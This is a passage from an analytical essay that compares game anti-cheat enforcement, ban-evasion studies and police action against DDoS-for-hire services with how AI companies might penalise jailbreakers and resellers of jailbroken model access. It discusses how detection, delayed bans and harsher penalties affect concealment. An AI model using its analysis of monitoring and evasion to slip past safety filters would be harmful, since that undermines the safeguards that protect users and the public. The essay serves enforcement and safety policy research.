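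This doesn't work for free games, so some companies ban the computer instead. They record the serial numbers of its parts and block the machine whichever account the player uses. Riot Games does this in Valorant, a free shooter. But Koskinas, a member of Riot's anti-cheat team, concedes in a January 2025 post, *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record*, that a determined cheater will eventually get back in.

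A hardware ban can also affect the wrong person, because people share and resell computers. Riot exempts internet cafés, where one cheater could otherwise lock out every later customer. Some cafés in Turkey had cheats already installed, so Riot began withdrawing the exemption from repeat offenders.

Riot can go further in South Korea, where players need a national identity number. Koskinas calls bans there "remarkably effective" because a cheater has to buy a new identity, but he gives no figures for how many return. He also says some cheaters from China avoid their local identity requirements by playing on servers elsewhere. An AI company that checked identities in only some countries should expect some users to avoid its checks in the same way.

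Making bans certain can also remove the reason to cheat discreetly. Koskinas reports that some Valorant players, expecting to be caught within a few games, now cheat as blatantly as they can until they are banned. Stigler described the same problem with flat penalties, which give offenders no reason to choose a lesser offense over a greater one.

### Why some bans arrive late

If a company bans people as soon as it detects a cheat, the cheat maker can change his software and try again. Suppose he needs 20 attempts to find a version that escapes detection. He could finish in 20 days with same-day bans, but would need 20 months if the company issued bans once a month. He would also find it harder to work out what had gone wrong, because his customers would have used several versions by then.

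Valve was already banning people in delayed waves when Blackburn and colleagues studied Steam in 2011. TechSpot reported a later wave in which 61,423 users received VAC bans in one day, compared with the usual 1,000 to 2,000. Valve had probably identified a new cheat and banned everyone who used it.

Delaying bans harms other players. If 1,000 detected cheaters each play five matches a day, a month's delay could spoil 150,000 matches. Riot limits this harm by treating public and private cheats differently. It bans users of public cheats at once and stops the match, but targets users of particular private cheats together, according to Ensigame's *Valorant developers can ban more than 10000 accounts per day*. Koskinas says that in 2024 the median Valorant cheater completed six games before being banned.

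An AI company could divide its cases in a similar way. It should sanction hobbyists quickly, because the evidence from Facebook suggests that quick sanctions change behaviour, and hobbyists have no product to improve in response. It could wait to act against a seller until it has linked his accounts, then close them all at once, unless his jailbreak already gets past the filters on dangerous subjects.

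### Penalties that leave the cheater in the game

In 2020 the developers of Call of Duty began matching suspected cheaters with each other, according to *Call Of Duty Warzone*, a news report from that year. The publisher, Activision, now calls this Limited Matchmaking and uses it while it investigates a player. It then bans the player or returns them to ordinary matches. PCGamesN's *228,000 Call of Duty cheaters have been banned* reports that under 0.15% of accounts are in these matches, though friends who join a suspect's team are placed in them too.

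Matching suspected cheaters with each other protects other players before the company is sure of its case, and an innocent suspect loses some enjoyable matches instead of his account. It also reveals less to the suspect than a ban does, though a player who keeps meeting obvious cheaters will probably guess why. AI customers don't play against each other, so the closest equivalent is to apply stricter filters to a suspected customer during an investigation.

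Activision also handicaps cheaters during a match. One measure, Disarm, takes away their weapons and even their fists, according to Wccftech's *CoD Ricochet Anti-Cheat Can Now Take Away Your Guns Mid-Match*. In August 2025, handicaps affected more than 55,000 cheaters, PC Gamer's *Activision says CoD's anti-cheat system is catching more miscreants than ever* reported. Some exposed themselves by complaining on social media that their weapons had vanished or their cars had exploded. A handicap makes detection obvious to the cheater, and a cheat maker can test against it almost as easily as against an instant ban. But it spoils the cheat immediately and lets the company keep watching how the software behaves.

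It would be dangerous for AI companies to copy the practice of secretly making a game worse for suspected cheaters. If an AI service secretly gave suspected jailbreakers worse answers, a nurse who asks about overdoses might be mistaken for one and given a wrong dose. Openly refusing to answer would protect her better.

Electronic Arts (EA), which publishes Battlefield 6, has added a milder step than the permanent bans the industry is known for. EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026) describes on-screen warnings for minor violations, which appear only when they will not interrupt play. EA was still deciding which conduct to include, and was considering violations ranging from climbing outside the map for an advantage to cooperating with rival teams. Players who do these things have not necessarily installed anything.

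### Stronger defences and more expensive cheats

To find out whether anti-cheat systems make a difference, Collins and colleagues built 14 tests that imitate parts of a cheat and ran them against 11 popular shooters. They ranked the games by what each system blocked or detected and how severely it responded. They then compared the ranking with cheat prices on 21 websites and with the status pages of nine sellers, which they followed for 37 days.

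| Game | Strength of defences among 11 games | Cheats followed | Average share of time working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | 1st | 17 | 50.0% |
| Fortnite | 2nd | 29 | 69.8% |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | 8th | 15 | 72.4% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | Joint 9th | 11 | 86.2% |
| Battlefield 1 | 11th | 3 | 98.0% |

Cheats for better-defended games cost more and worked less of the time. The strength of a game's defenses had a correlation of 0.948 with the price of its cheats, where 1 would be a perfect match, and −0.765 with how much of the time they worked. A game's popularity had almost no relationship with the price of its cheats (−0.101).

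These are correlations across only 11 games, and the sellers reported whether their own cheats worked. The ranking also mixes detection with punishment. Valorant finished above Fortnite partly because it responded more harshly, so the study can't show how much of the higher price comes from better detection rather than harsher bans. In most of the games, at least one cheat worked throughout. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) also concludes from these results that strong defences make cheating more expensive without ending it.

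Higher prices for tools that get around AI safety filters would discourage casual buyers first. A hobbyist might pay $10 for a month of unrestricted horror stories but not $100, while someone planning a serious crime might pay either price.

### How cheating spreads

Removing one cheater might also prevent others from starting. *Cheaters in the Steam Community Gaming Social Network* (Blackburn, Simha and colleagues, 2011) covers about 12.5 million Steam accounts, of which more than 720,000 had a ban from Valve's anti-cheat system (VAC). Players with more banned friends were more likely to be banned later. That could mean friends learn to cheat from each other, or just that people inclined to cheat befriend each other.

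Valve displays bans publicly on players' profiles. Over roughly six months, 43% of newly banned players lost more friends than they gained, compared with 25% of other players. Some of the banned players may have removed their friends themselves, since one went from 200 friends to none. Even so, a public ban probably carries some shame, which a private notice about an AI account would not.

*Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (Kim and Tsvetkova, 2020) examines whether cheating spreads between strangers. It uses data from almost 1.15 million matches of PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds, a game in which up to 100 people fight until one player or team is left. The company that ran the server published daily lists of players banned for cheating, 6,161 of whom appeared in the month studied.

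The researchers counted how many players began to cheat within seven days of watching cheaters kill others or being killed by one. To estimate how many such cases chance would produce, they shuffled the players' identities within each match 1,000 times. Neither experience alone had a detectable effect. Cheating appeared to spread only among players who had experienced both, each more than once.

The main weakness is that the lists gave the date of the ban but not when the player began cheating. For about 70% of cheaters, the researchers placed the start two days before the ban. They also could not see cheaters whom the company never caught.

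If the result holds, a game company can slow the spread of cheating by removing cheaters before they meet the same opponents repeatedly. This probably wouldn't work for AI services, because their users don't compete against jailbreakers and so have no losses to retaliate for.

### What the companies report

Publishers release many enforcement figures, usually ones that make them look good. Activision banned 228,000 Call of Duty players between the launch of Black Ops 6 in October 2024 and March 2025. During a trial of the next game in October 2025, it said it stopped 97% of cheaters within 30 minutes of their first sign-in, according to Console & PC Gaming. It had banned more than 263,000 players in 2026 by an unspecified date that year, according to a GamesRadar+ headline. A rising number of bans could mean that Activision catches more cheaters or that more people cheat.

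Riot and EA also publish the share of matches with a cheater, which is closer to what players care about. Riot's figure for ranked Valorant games was below 1% worldwide in January 2025. It had briefly reached 10% in Brazil over the holidays, when Riot's staff were away and could not release new detections. This is fairly good evidence that the low rate depends on constantly updating detections, and not only on past bans deterring cheaters.

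EA's monthly figures for Battlefield 6 include suspected as well as confirmed cheaters. EA also counts the cheat programs, sellers and related communities with self-reported problems, from a broken feature to complete closure.

| Month in 2026 | Matches affected, start of month | Matches affected, end of month | Cheat programs and sellers in trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 2.39% | 4.68% | 91 of 99 |
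| May | 4.81% | 5.09% | 101 of 110 |
| June | 5.52% | 6.59% | 107 of 112 |

The share of affected matches more than doubled while EA counted over 90% of sellers as being in trouble. That count is therefore a poor measure of success, presumably because a product with one broken feature can still sell. But the rise in affected matches was partly false. In August, EA found that its estimate was inflated because players had been reporting highly skilled opponents, especially those in vehicles. It changed the formula to exclude players who had been reported for a long time but showed no other sign of cheating.

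Cheaters affected 5.61% of matches on 11 May. The next day, EA released several new detections that it had been saving for the start of ranked play, and by 19 May the rate had fallen to 3.14%. Cheat makers then switched techniques, and EA reported that the rate was back to 5.09% by the end of the month. About four-fifths of the improvement had disappeared in less than two weeks. An AI company that measures a new safeguard only in its first week could similarly overestimate its lasting effect.

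### Wrongful bans and how companies corrected them

Valve tells players that updated video-card drivers will not trigger a VAC ban, but in 2023 an AMD driver did. A new feature in the driver changed how Counter-Strike 2 ran, and VAC treated this as a cheat, according to HotHardware's *Valve Counter Strike 2 Ban Wave Obliterates Seemingly Innocent Accounts*. AMD withdrew the feature and Valve lifted the bans. Within hours of an update in January 2026, dozens of players complained of wrongful bans, including one who had designed a map that the update added. Valve reversed those bans too, according to PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players*.

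Valve takes no appeals, so it corrects mistaken bans on its own initiative. CSDB's *What to Do If You Get VAC Banned in CS:GO* notes that Valve's release notes for December 2025 and January 2026 both record small numbers of reversals, and that Valve has never said how long a review takes. This works best when one fault affects many players at once and they complain together. It works less well for a single player whose unusual software triggers VAC, because he can't appeal and no one else is complaining about the same fault.

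Human review doesn't prevent every mistake either. In September 2026, a streamer reported a cheater in the shooter WARDOGS and received a permanent ban himself. The developer, Bulkhead, uses AI to detect suspects and people to check them, but a human moderator confused the two players, according to yasimas (2026), in *新作FPSの「AIアンチチート」で有名配信者が誤BAN、CEOが謝罪*. Bulkhead's chief executive apologised, and the company lifted the ban quickly, probably in part because the streamer was well known.

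EA avoids some wrongful bans by blocking forbidden programs before it resorts to banning players. If a player starts Battlefield 6 with such a program running, a warning appears and the two cannot run together. Some of these programs change how a keyboard or controller behaves, and disabled players may rely on them, so EA names devices those players can use instead. The same approach would suit tools like the doctoral student's, which have both honest and harmful uses. An AI company could block the tool's traffic and tell her how to get permission before it considers closing her account.

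### What the lawsuits achieved

The leading American case is *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY had sold about 120,000 licences by 2008 for Glider, a program that played World of Warcraft automatically. The appeal court held that players who used Glider broke their contract with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright. MDY was still liable under the DMCA, because Glider was a tool for getting past Warden, the detection program that controlled access to the live game. A court order had already stopped sales of Glider. The case was a successful use of anti-circumvention law against a cheat seller, although Collins and colleagues wrote that they knew of none.

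The ruling is useful to an AI company because the court accepted that a system for detecting forbidden software can control access to an online service. But Warden could shut a player out of the game, while an AI safeguard usually blocks only one answer. The Copyright Office has also said that Section 1201 does not cover jailbreak prompts.

Blizzard also sued Bossland, a German seller of cheats. A court in Germany rejected its copyright claim, but Bossland did not defend itself in the United States, where a judge awarded Blizzard $8 million. Bossland later closed.

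Bungie, the developer of Destiny 2, sued several cheat sellers. It won $6.7 million from Lavi Cheats and nearly $12 million from Veteran Cheats, with most of the second award calculated at $2,000 for each of 5,848 sales. In its case against AimJunkies, a judge at first dismissed the copyright claim. An arbitrator then awarded Bungie about $4.4 million, largely for circumvention, and in 2024 a jury found copyright infringement but awarded only about $63,000.

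Collins and colleagues checked what had happened to the sites Bungie sued. Only one, Ring-1, still sold a cheat for Destiny 2, but all of them remained in business. The lawsuits largely protected Bungie's game and left the sellers free to concentrate on other companies' games. Similarly, if an AI company sued a seller who offers access to several models, the seller might drop that company's model and keep selling access to the rest.

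In *Activision v. EngineOwning*, a California judge awarded about $14.5 million in May 2024 against EngineOwning, a largely German-run business that had not defended itself. The award was the legal minimum of $200 for each of 72,328 downloads. The judge also ordered the defendants to hand over their web address. Activision had sued in January 2022, but the lawsuit had evidently not driven customers away by late 2023, when EngineOwning had about 510,000 visits a month, the most of the 21 sites that Collins and colleagues listed.

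European copyright law helps game companies less. In *Sony v. Datel* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice considered software that changed temporary values in a console's memory, for instance to give a player unlimited turbo boosts in a racing game. The court held that the EU's directive on computer programs protects a program's code but not these values, as long as changing them doesn't let anyone copy or recreate the program. A company may still have claims for breach of contract or unfair competition. A jailbreak prompt changes no code, so a copyright claim against someone who publishes one looks even weaker.

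Companies report more closures than the court cases suggest. In the year after Black Ops 6 appeared, Activision disrupted 295 resellers, 53 of which (about 18%) closed permanently, and took down 11 main suppliers, according to Windows Central's *Activision drops a year-end anti-cheat recap for Black Ops 7*. In April 2026, EA reported that 116 of the 226 threats it had tracked were inactive or abandoned. Neither company says how many of the people involved started again under another name, but Koskinas says that many cheats advertised on TikTok are rebranded old ones that Riot already detects.

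### Where the comparison breaks down

A cheat runs on the player's own computer, which the game company does not control. To find cheats, Riot and others install software with deep access to the machine, and players have objected on privacy and security grounds. An AI company runs the model itself, so it can inspect every request without access to the customer's computer. But a VAC-style search for known software will miss a reworded jailbreak, and a web service cannot easily ban a computer by the serial numbers of its parts.

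Game companies also get help from the cheaters' opponents. Players see who killed them, can often watch a replay, and report what looks suspicious. They make mistakes, as EA discovered, but they draw attention to cheats that the software missed. A jailbreaker has no opponent to report the attempt, so if the filters miss it, the AI company may hear of it only when the output causes harm elsewhere.

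Many players lose more from a ban than AI customers, who mainly lose a subscription and some saved work. Someone who has spent years building up a Steam account can lose access to games he paid for and to items worth thousands of dollars. A Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC) ban is therefore likely to deter a player more than an account ban would deter an AI hobbyist, so permanent bans may not work as well for AI.

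A banned player also has no equivalent substitute. He can play Counter-Strike alone or on an unprotected server, but ranked matches against strangers exist only on Valve's servers. Someone banned from an AI service can switch to an open-weight model. That may be good enough for the hobbyist's horror stories, but it is less useful to a seller whose customers are paying for a particular company's strongest model.

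The harm from cheating is also easier to undo. When Riot bans a cheater, it can restore the ranking points that opponents lost, and in 2025 it began doing so automatically. An AI company cannot take back instructions for a weapon, so letting an offender continue while it gathers evidence is riskier.

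## Whether harsh penalties produce stealthier evasion

Cheat makers respond to new detection methods by changing their software. Critics of harsh penalties expect people who bypass AI safeguards to respond to bans similarly, by learning to hide. Most offenders hide to some degree, so the claim must be stricter to be testable: harsher penalties make misconduct harder to detect, or move it out of the company's sight, enough to cancel out their deterrent effect. If a penalty drives away half of a company's jailbreakers and makes the rest slightly harder to find, it has still worked.

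### How much an offender will spend on hiding

In Becker's simplest formula, offenders cannot change their risk of a penalty. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, studied offenders who can spend resources to reduce that risk, and concluded that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one.

A simple version of the idea starts with someone who has decided to offend and spends an amount a on hiding, in money or effort. He chooses a to make his total burden as small as possible:

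p(a) × S + a

where S is the penalty and p(a) is his chance of receiving it. Suppose that spending lowers this chance as follows:

p(a) = p₀ × e^(−a/k)

Here p₀ is his risk if he spends nothing, and k is larger when hiding is more difficult. Every k dollars he spends cuts his risk by about 63%. He stops when another dollar would save him less than a dollar in expected penalty, which happens at

a = k × ln(p₀S / k)

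By then his risk has fallen to k / S. If p₀S is no larger than k, hiding isn't worth even the first dollar, so he doesn't hide.

With p₀ = 0.5 and k = $50, the results are:

| Penalty | Spending on hiding | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Total burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | 50% | $50 | $50 |
| $200 | $35 | 25% | $50 | $85 |
| $1,000 | $115 | 5% | $50 | $165 |

Raising the penalty from $200 to $1,000 makes offending about $80 more expensive, so some people will give up. But those who continue hide better, and the company now catches one offender in twenty instead of one in four. The expected penalty stays at $50, so the extra $80 is entirely the cost of hiding. A harsher penalty can therefore deter some people while making the remaining offenders harder to catch.

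Which effect is larger depends on how much offenders stand to gain. If 1,000 people have gains spread evenly between $0 and $200, about 577 of them offend under the $200 penalty and the company misses 433. Under the $1,000 penalty, only about 174 offend and the company misses 166, so the harsher penalty is clearly better even though most of the remaining offenders escape. If all 1,000 people stood to gain $500, all of them would offend under either penalty, and the harsher one would raise the number missed from 750 to 950.

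A company also has better options than a heavier penalty. Suppose it wants to raise the burden from $85 to $100. Raising the penalty to about $272 would do this, but would cut detection to 18%. The company could instead improve its monitoring until careless offenders faced a 68% risk of detection, and detection of careful ones would stay at 25%. It could also make hiding twice as difficult (k = $100), for example by linking accounts through traces that are hard to change. Nobody would then bother to hide, and the company would catch half of all offenders.

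The exponential curve is only an illustration, and real offenders seldom know their risk. But the threshold for hiding does fit the Valorant players who cheat blatantly because they expect a quick ban. Their accounts are free, so they lose little when Riot closes them and have no reason to hide their cheating.

### Four responses to a ban

A person who faces a ban can quit, hide better, return on a new account or move elsewhere. The company cannot easily tell these responses apart from its logs. An account shows no further violations whether its owner has quit, learned to avoid the classifiers or switched to an open-weight model. Someone who returns under a false name looks like a new offender. If a company doubles its penalties and then sees half as many flagged requests, violations may have fallen, or more of them may be going undetected.

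### People who return to Wikipedia

In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022), Niverthi, Verma and Kumar studied people who came back to Wikipedia after a ban. They took groups of accounts that Wikipedia's moderators had traced to the same owner, and matched banned accounts with the accounts their owners opened next. This produced 32,661 pairs from 8,551 owners, so moderators had caught the average owner coming back nearly four times. The researchers analysed only the first pair from each owner.

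These evaders had been careful before their first ban. Their original accounts lasted a median of 18 days, compared with 4 hours for other banned users. They typically edited seven pages instead of one, left hours rather than minutes between edits, and swore less. They do not seem to have disguised themselves much better afterwards, since their new accounts resembled the old ones in username, pages edited and writing style. Given one evader's new account and one innocent newcomer's, a program trained on such signs would pick out the evader about 85% of the time.

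On this evidence, people who evade bans were often careful before they were banned, and did not become careful because of the ban. But the sample favours that conclusion, because it contains only people whom Wikipedia caught at least twice. Anyone who returned with a different style and different interests would probably be missing. Niverthi and colleagues cite a Reddit figure that moderators identify only 10% of evaders. The study also did not compare harsher and milder penalties, so it cannot show whether a milder one would have led to less evasion.

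AI companies hold a lot of text from each customer and could try the same kind of matching, though this would reduce privacy somewhat. It would work better on a hobbyist than on a seller, because a seller's accounts are full of his own customers' writing.

### Communities that leave

The studies of Reddit's community bans described earlier mostly followed people who stayed on Reddit. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. The_Donald was a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, and Incels was for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. The researchers compared the four months before each move with the four months after.

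Both communities shrank, The_Donald from 80,002 users on Reddit in the first period to 38,510 on its new site in the second, and Incels from 18,088 to 2,270. Both also attracted fewer newcomers. The people who moved had been more active than average on Reddit, and in The_Donald's case their posts became more toxic and more hostile towards political opponents. Most changes in Incels members' posts were too small to distinguish from chance.

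The difference in size may be partly due to how much notice each community had. Reddit hid The_Donald from its search results in June 2019 and stopped most members from posting eight months later. In the meantime, the forum's moderators built a backup site and advertised it to members. Reddit banned Incels only about two weeks after hiding it from search results. Supporters of the strict view could reasonably cite The_Donald as a group that used a warning to prepare its move, although two communities are too few to settle the question.

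In December 2025, Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak without warning. The forum was devoted to getting around AI safeguards and had over 229,000 users. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, reported the closure the same day. Reddit's notice cited a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. Displaced members were already filling Discord chat servers, and some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. X also banned jailbreaking, in terms that took effect on 15 January 2026.

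It is not known how many members moved or what they did next. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose communities that had moved to public websites, and noted that a loose network of private channels would be much harder to study. The jailbreak forum's members seem to have scattered into such a network.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) offers some indirect evidence of the effects of enforcement. It describes discussions on criminal forums in which people asked for Claude jailbreaks and were told that easy public ones were no longer available, that Reddit had banned the dedicated forums, and that new jailbreaks were costly to develop because the accounts eventually got closed. Enforcement had apparently made jailbreaking harder for people who rely on others' methods. It may have had less effect on skilled attackers, who leave far fewer traces on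 such forums.

Closing a public forum also makes it harder for AI companies to learn about weaknesses in their systems. Their staff could read r/ChatGPTJailbreak and fix the weaknesses they found there, much as developers learned from the public collections of early ChatGPT jailbreaks. They cannot read a private Discord server unless somebody lets them in.

### Police action against attacks for hire

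Police have acted for years against services that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a computer or website with traffic until it stops working properly. This market resembles the one for AI circumvention tools. The services typically charge $10 to $20 a month and let people with little technical skill launch attacks, often against opponents in online games. Many customers wrongly believe this is legal.

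In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used decoy servers to measure the effects of police action. These servers record the intended victims when attackers try to use them. The researchers looked for weeks in which attacks fell below the expected trend. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) used four separate sets of attack data to examine a larger police campaign in 2022 and 2023.

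| Action | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its DDoS-for-hire section (October 2016) | −30% | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentences a man linked to vDOS, a large service (December 2017) | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police in several countries close Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators (April 2018) | −21% | 3 weeks |
| A US court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, alongside other actions (October 2018) | −40% | 8 weeks |
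| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three people (December 2018) | −32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize the addresses of 48 services (December 2022) | −20% to −40% | At most 6 weeks |
| Police seize the addresses of 11 services (May 2023) | No clear effect | None |

Arrests and court cases had no consistent effect. Attacks fell after two of the sentences, but others, including a two-year sentence in 2017 for the operator of the Titaniumstresser service, made no visible difference. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks after the Webstresser takedown, probably in revenge because Dutch police had led it.

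Takedowns had clearer but temporary effects. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) used traffic data from internet providers in *DDoS Hide & Seek* and also found only a temporary reduction after the December 2018 action. Vu and colleagues caution that attacks often decline around Christmas anyway, so the December 2022 seizures may have caused only part of the fall in attacks.

The closure of the HackForums section is the nearest parallel to Reddit's ban of the jailbreak forum. A replacement forum gained almost 800 members before it shut in 2018, and customers scattered among Discord and Telegram channels that each promoted a single service. Attacks nevertheless stayed below trend for 13 weeks, so closing a meeting place can reduce misconduct for a while even when the sellers remain in business.

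### Quitting, returning and hiding among the sellers

Of the 48 services seized in 2022, 23 never returned. The owners of two said they were quitting, and offered their web addresses and code for sale or looked for freelance programming work. The other 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, but attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than before the seizure. In 2023, police seized 11 services, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned. The 2022 seizures probably drove out the less committed sellers and left those whom another seizure would not discourage.

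These DDoS-for-hire sellers could not hide very well, because customers had to be able to find them. Of the 25 that returned after the first wave, 19 used almost the same name as before. Concealment had already lost sellers customers earlier, when PayPal closed their accounts and they switched to cryptocurrency. Collier and colleagues cite a study of one such service, vDOS, in which only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal moved to Bitcoin.

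Most customers made little effort to hide. Vu and colleagues recorded 2.7 million visits to the seized sites and to fake ones set up by British police, and only about 2% came through a known proxy, which conceals a visitor's address. Proxy use peaked two weeks after the first wave of seizures and then declined. But these figures exclude people who were scared away from the sites by the seizures or had moved to channels the researchers weren't watching.

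There are two signs of stealth or displacement. The share of seized addresses registered in the United States fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second, which suggests that some sellers moved out of the FBI's reach. And from March 2019, a few months after the FBI's earlier operation, the services' published totals kept growing while the decoys recorded little growth. Collier and colleagues believe the sellers had moved to a type of attack that the decoys do not detect. This is the closest any of these studies comes to confirming the claim, because police appeared to have reduced attacks for longer than they had. But the sellers may have switched for commercial reasons, since websites had become better at blocking the older type of attack.

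### Warnings instead of arrests

From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that told people in Britain who searched for DDoS services that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had been rising but stopped growing while the adverts ran. Attacks on American targets, which normally followed a similar pattern, kept increasing. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. The adverts included no threat of a new penalty, so they gave people little extra reason to hide. Their effect ended soon after they stopped running.

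Other countries have not clearly repeated this success. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, evaluated seven police campaigns in six European countries, with six similar countries for comparison. They found mixed results and concluded that the adverts were not clearly effective in the short term. The British result may therefore be partly due to circumstances in Britain at the time.

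Police now combine warnings with takedowns. In April 2026, 21 countries sent over 75,000 warning emails and letters to people who had used DDoS-for-hire services, took down 53 web addresses and made four arrests, according to a Europol statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF*. By then, American authorities had seized more than 100 addresses over four years, yet the U.S. Justice Department acknowledges in *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* that such services have "continued to proliferate".

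### Resellers and open-weight models

People who leave AI services because of bans could go to sellers who provide hidden access to the same models, or to open-weight models that no company monitors.

Most illicit sellers still seem to depend on the big AI companies. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* reports that by the end of 2025 the market had consolidated around services selling jailbroken access to commercial models, though sellers often claimed to have uncensored models of their own. Rapid7 (2026) found a similar mix of jailbreaks and repackaged commercial services, along with some modified open-weight models. Both are security companies with an interest in describing a serious threat, but this finding makes criminals look less independent than they claim to be. It also means an AI company's bans can still hurt them.

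An AI company sees only a reseller's accounts, so the reseller's customers are hidden from it whether or not they want to be. Many use resellers to get around high prices and regional restrictions rather than to avoid a penalty. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes the market's growth to the same causes. Dangerous customers become harder to identify as a reseller gains more honest ones.

Some criminals try open-weight models to avoid bans, but those on the forums that Check Point Research monitored in early 2026 were mostly disappointed. They estimated that a good private system would cost between $5,000 and $50,000, and complained that the models made things up. One vendor of attack tools called running a model locally "more of a burden than something productive". At that point, these drawbacks were limiting how far bans pushed criminals toward open-weight models.

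That protection is shrinking, as open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading companies' models by July 2026, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that open-weight models already speed up the work of expert attackers, though nobody can simply tell one to run an entire campaign. It also describes a hacker who used two commercial models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in attacks on at least 14 companies, so monitored services still appealed to some attackers.

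The supply of alternatives has grown quickly. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on the website Hugging Face from which people had deliberately removed the safety training. After November 2025, the number of new ones rose from about 89 a month to 338. By July 2026 the security company ThreatDown had found over 6,000 models with labels such as "uncensored", and users had downloaded these models more than 22 million times in 30 days.

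This growth began when new software made the modification much easier, so it should not be read as flight from bans. 10a Labs classified only 25% of the 1,643 applications built on such models as explicitly malicious, and the rest could have had honest or harmful uses. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a 2025 study of uncensored models in cybercrime, found only 32 listings that mentioned them on three underground forums. Displacement to these models is hard to reverse, though. Other accounts copy them so widely that they remain available after the original disappears, and a person who has one working at home has little reason to return to a monitored service.

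### Why the effect remains unmeasured

No AI company has published a measurement of how its penalties affect stealth. The companies' reports are mostly about offenders they caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for example, is built around case studies of scams and influence operations that the company detected. Such cases don't show how many others went undetected, or whether the people behind those became more careful after the last round of bans. The ScopeCreep programmer OpenAI described abandoned each account after one conversation, but nobody knows whether he would have been less stealthy under milder penalties.

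Companies often change their filters, rules and models. If detections fall in the month after a company introduces harsher penalties, a new classifier or model could be responsible.

A company could overcome part of this problem with two detectors that work in different ways. Only the first would lead to penalties. The second, perhaps a team reading a random sample of conversations, would exist purely for measurement. If the first finds n₁ violations in the same sample, the second finds n₂ and both find m, a standard estimate of the true number is

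n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose that before penalties are made harsher, the first detector finds 200 violations and the second finds 150, with 60 found by both. The estimated total is 500, of which the first detector caught 40%. After the change, they find 100 and 120, with 24 found by both. The company's usual statistics would show that violations had halved, but the estimated total is still 500, and the first detector now catches only 20% of them. The harsher penalties have made violations harder to detect without reducing their number.

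The estimate assumes that people who fool one detector are no more likely than others to fool the second. Skilled evaders would probably fool both, so the true number would be higher. To show that the penalty caused the change, the company would also have to randomly assign offenders different penalties for the same minor offence and apply both detectors to each group. Even then, it would lose track of anyone who moved to an open-weight model.

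### Who would go into hiding

Harsh penalties are most likely to produce stealthier evasion when someone gains a great deal from misconduct, can hide easily and does not need customers to find him. A person seeking help with a weapon may meet all these conditions. A heavier penalty is unlikely to make him quit and may make him more careful. The company should still close his account at once, because he may need only one more answer, but better detection would help more than threatening a harsher penalty.

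The seller also has a lot to gain, and he can spread the cost of hiding over all his customers. Unlike the lone attacker, he has to advertise. Police made test purchases to confirm what DDoS-for-hire services were selling, and an AI company could buy access from the seller to find out which accounts his traffic passes through. If he responds by dealing only with people he knows, he will be harder to catch but have fewer customers.

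A doctoral student who publishes her research on safety filters under her own name cannot hide it. If harsh penalties frighten her, she is more likely to drop the project or test a different company's model, and the first company will not hear about the flaws she would have found.

The hobbyist has the least reason to hide. A week's suspension from a $20 subscription costs him much less than the $100 at which concealment becomes worthwhile in the example above. If he were permanently banned, he might find the ban worth evading, or he might switch to an open-weight model.

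## How often the wrong person is punished

A customer who has broken no rule doesn't know he is under suspicion, so he can't respond to the threat of a ban as offenders can, by quitting, hiding or moving elsewhere. How often companies punish such customers depends partly on how accurate their detectors are and how rare the offence is.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, and 0.1% of them (10,000) belong to people who commit a serious offence, such as selling jailbroken access. Its detector flags 90% of the offenders and 0.5% of everyone else. The company would get 9,000 correct flags and 49,950 wrong ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be right.

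In general, the share of flags that are right is

π × s / (π × s + (1 − π) × f)

where π is the share of customers who offend, s is the share of offenders the detector catches, and f is the share of innocent customers it flags. When offenders are rare, f matters far more than s. A detector that caught every offender would still be right only 17% of the time. For 95% of its flags to be right, the company would have to cut f to about 0.005%, or one false positive for every 21,000 innocent customers.

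The same detector would be much more reliable for a common offence. If a quarter of customers were jailbreaking the model, about 98% of the detector's flags would be right. False flags are therefore a bigger problem when a company looks for rare and serious offences, which it is also most tempted to punish without a warning.

A flag is also more likely to be right in a group the company already has reason to suspect. If half of the accounts that share a payment card with a known seller belonged to offenders, more than 99% of the flags in that group would be right.

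### What human review and repeated flags add

Suppose staff read the conversations behind all 58,950 flags and confirm 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The company would then ban 8,550 offenders and 4,995 innocent customers, so 63% of its bans would be right. At ten minutes per flag, the work would take about 9,800 hours, or a year for five or six people, which a company of that size can afford. If the reviewers hurried and confirmed every flag, 15% of the bans would be right.

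The company could instead wait for a second flag before punishing anyone. If the detector's mistakes were random, 8,100 offenders and about 250 innocent customers would get a second flag, so 97% of the people flagged twice would be offenders.

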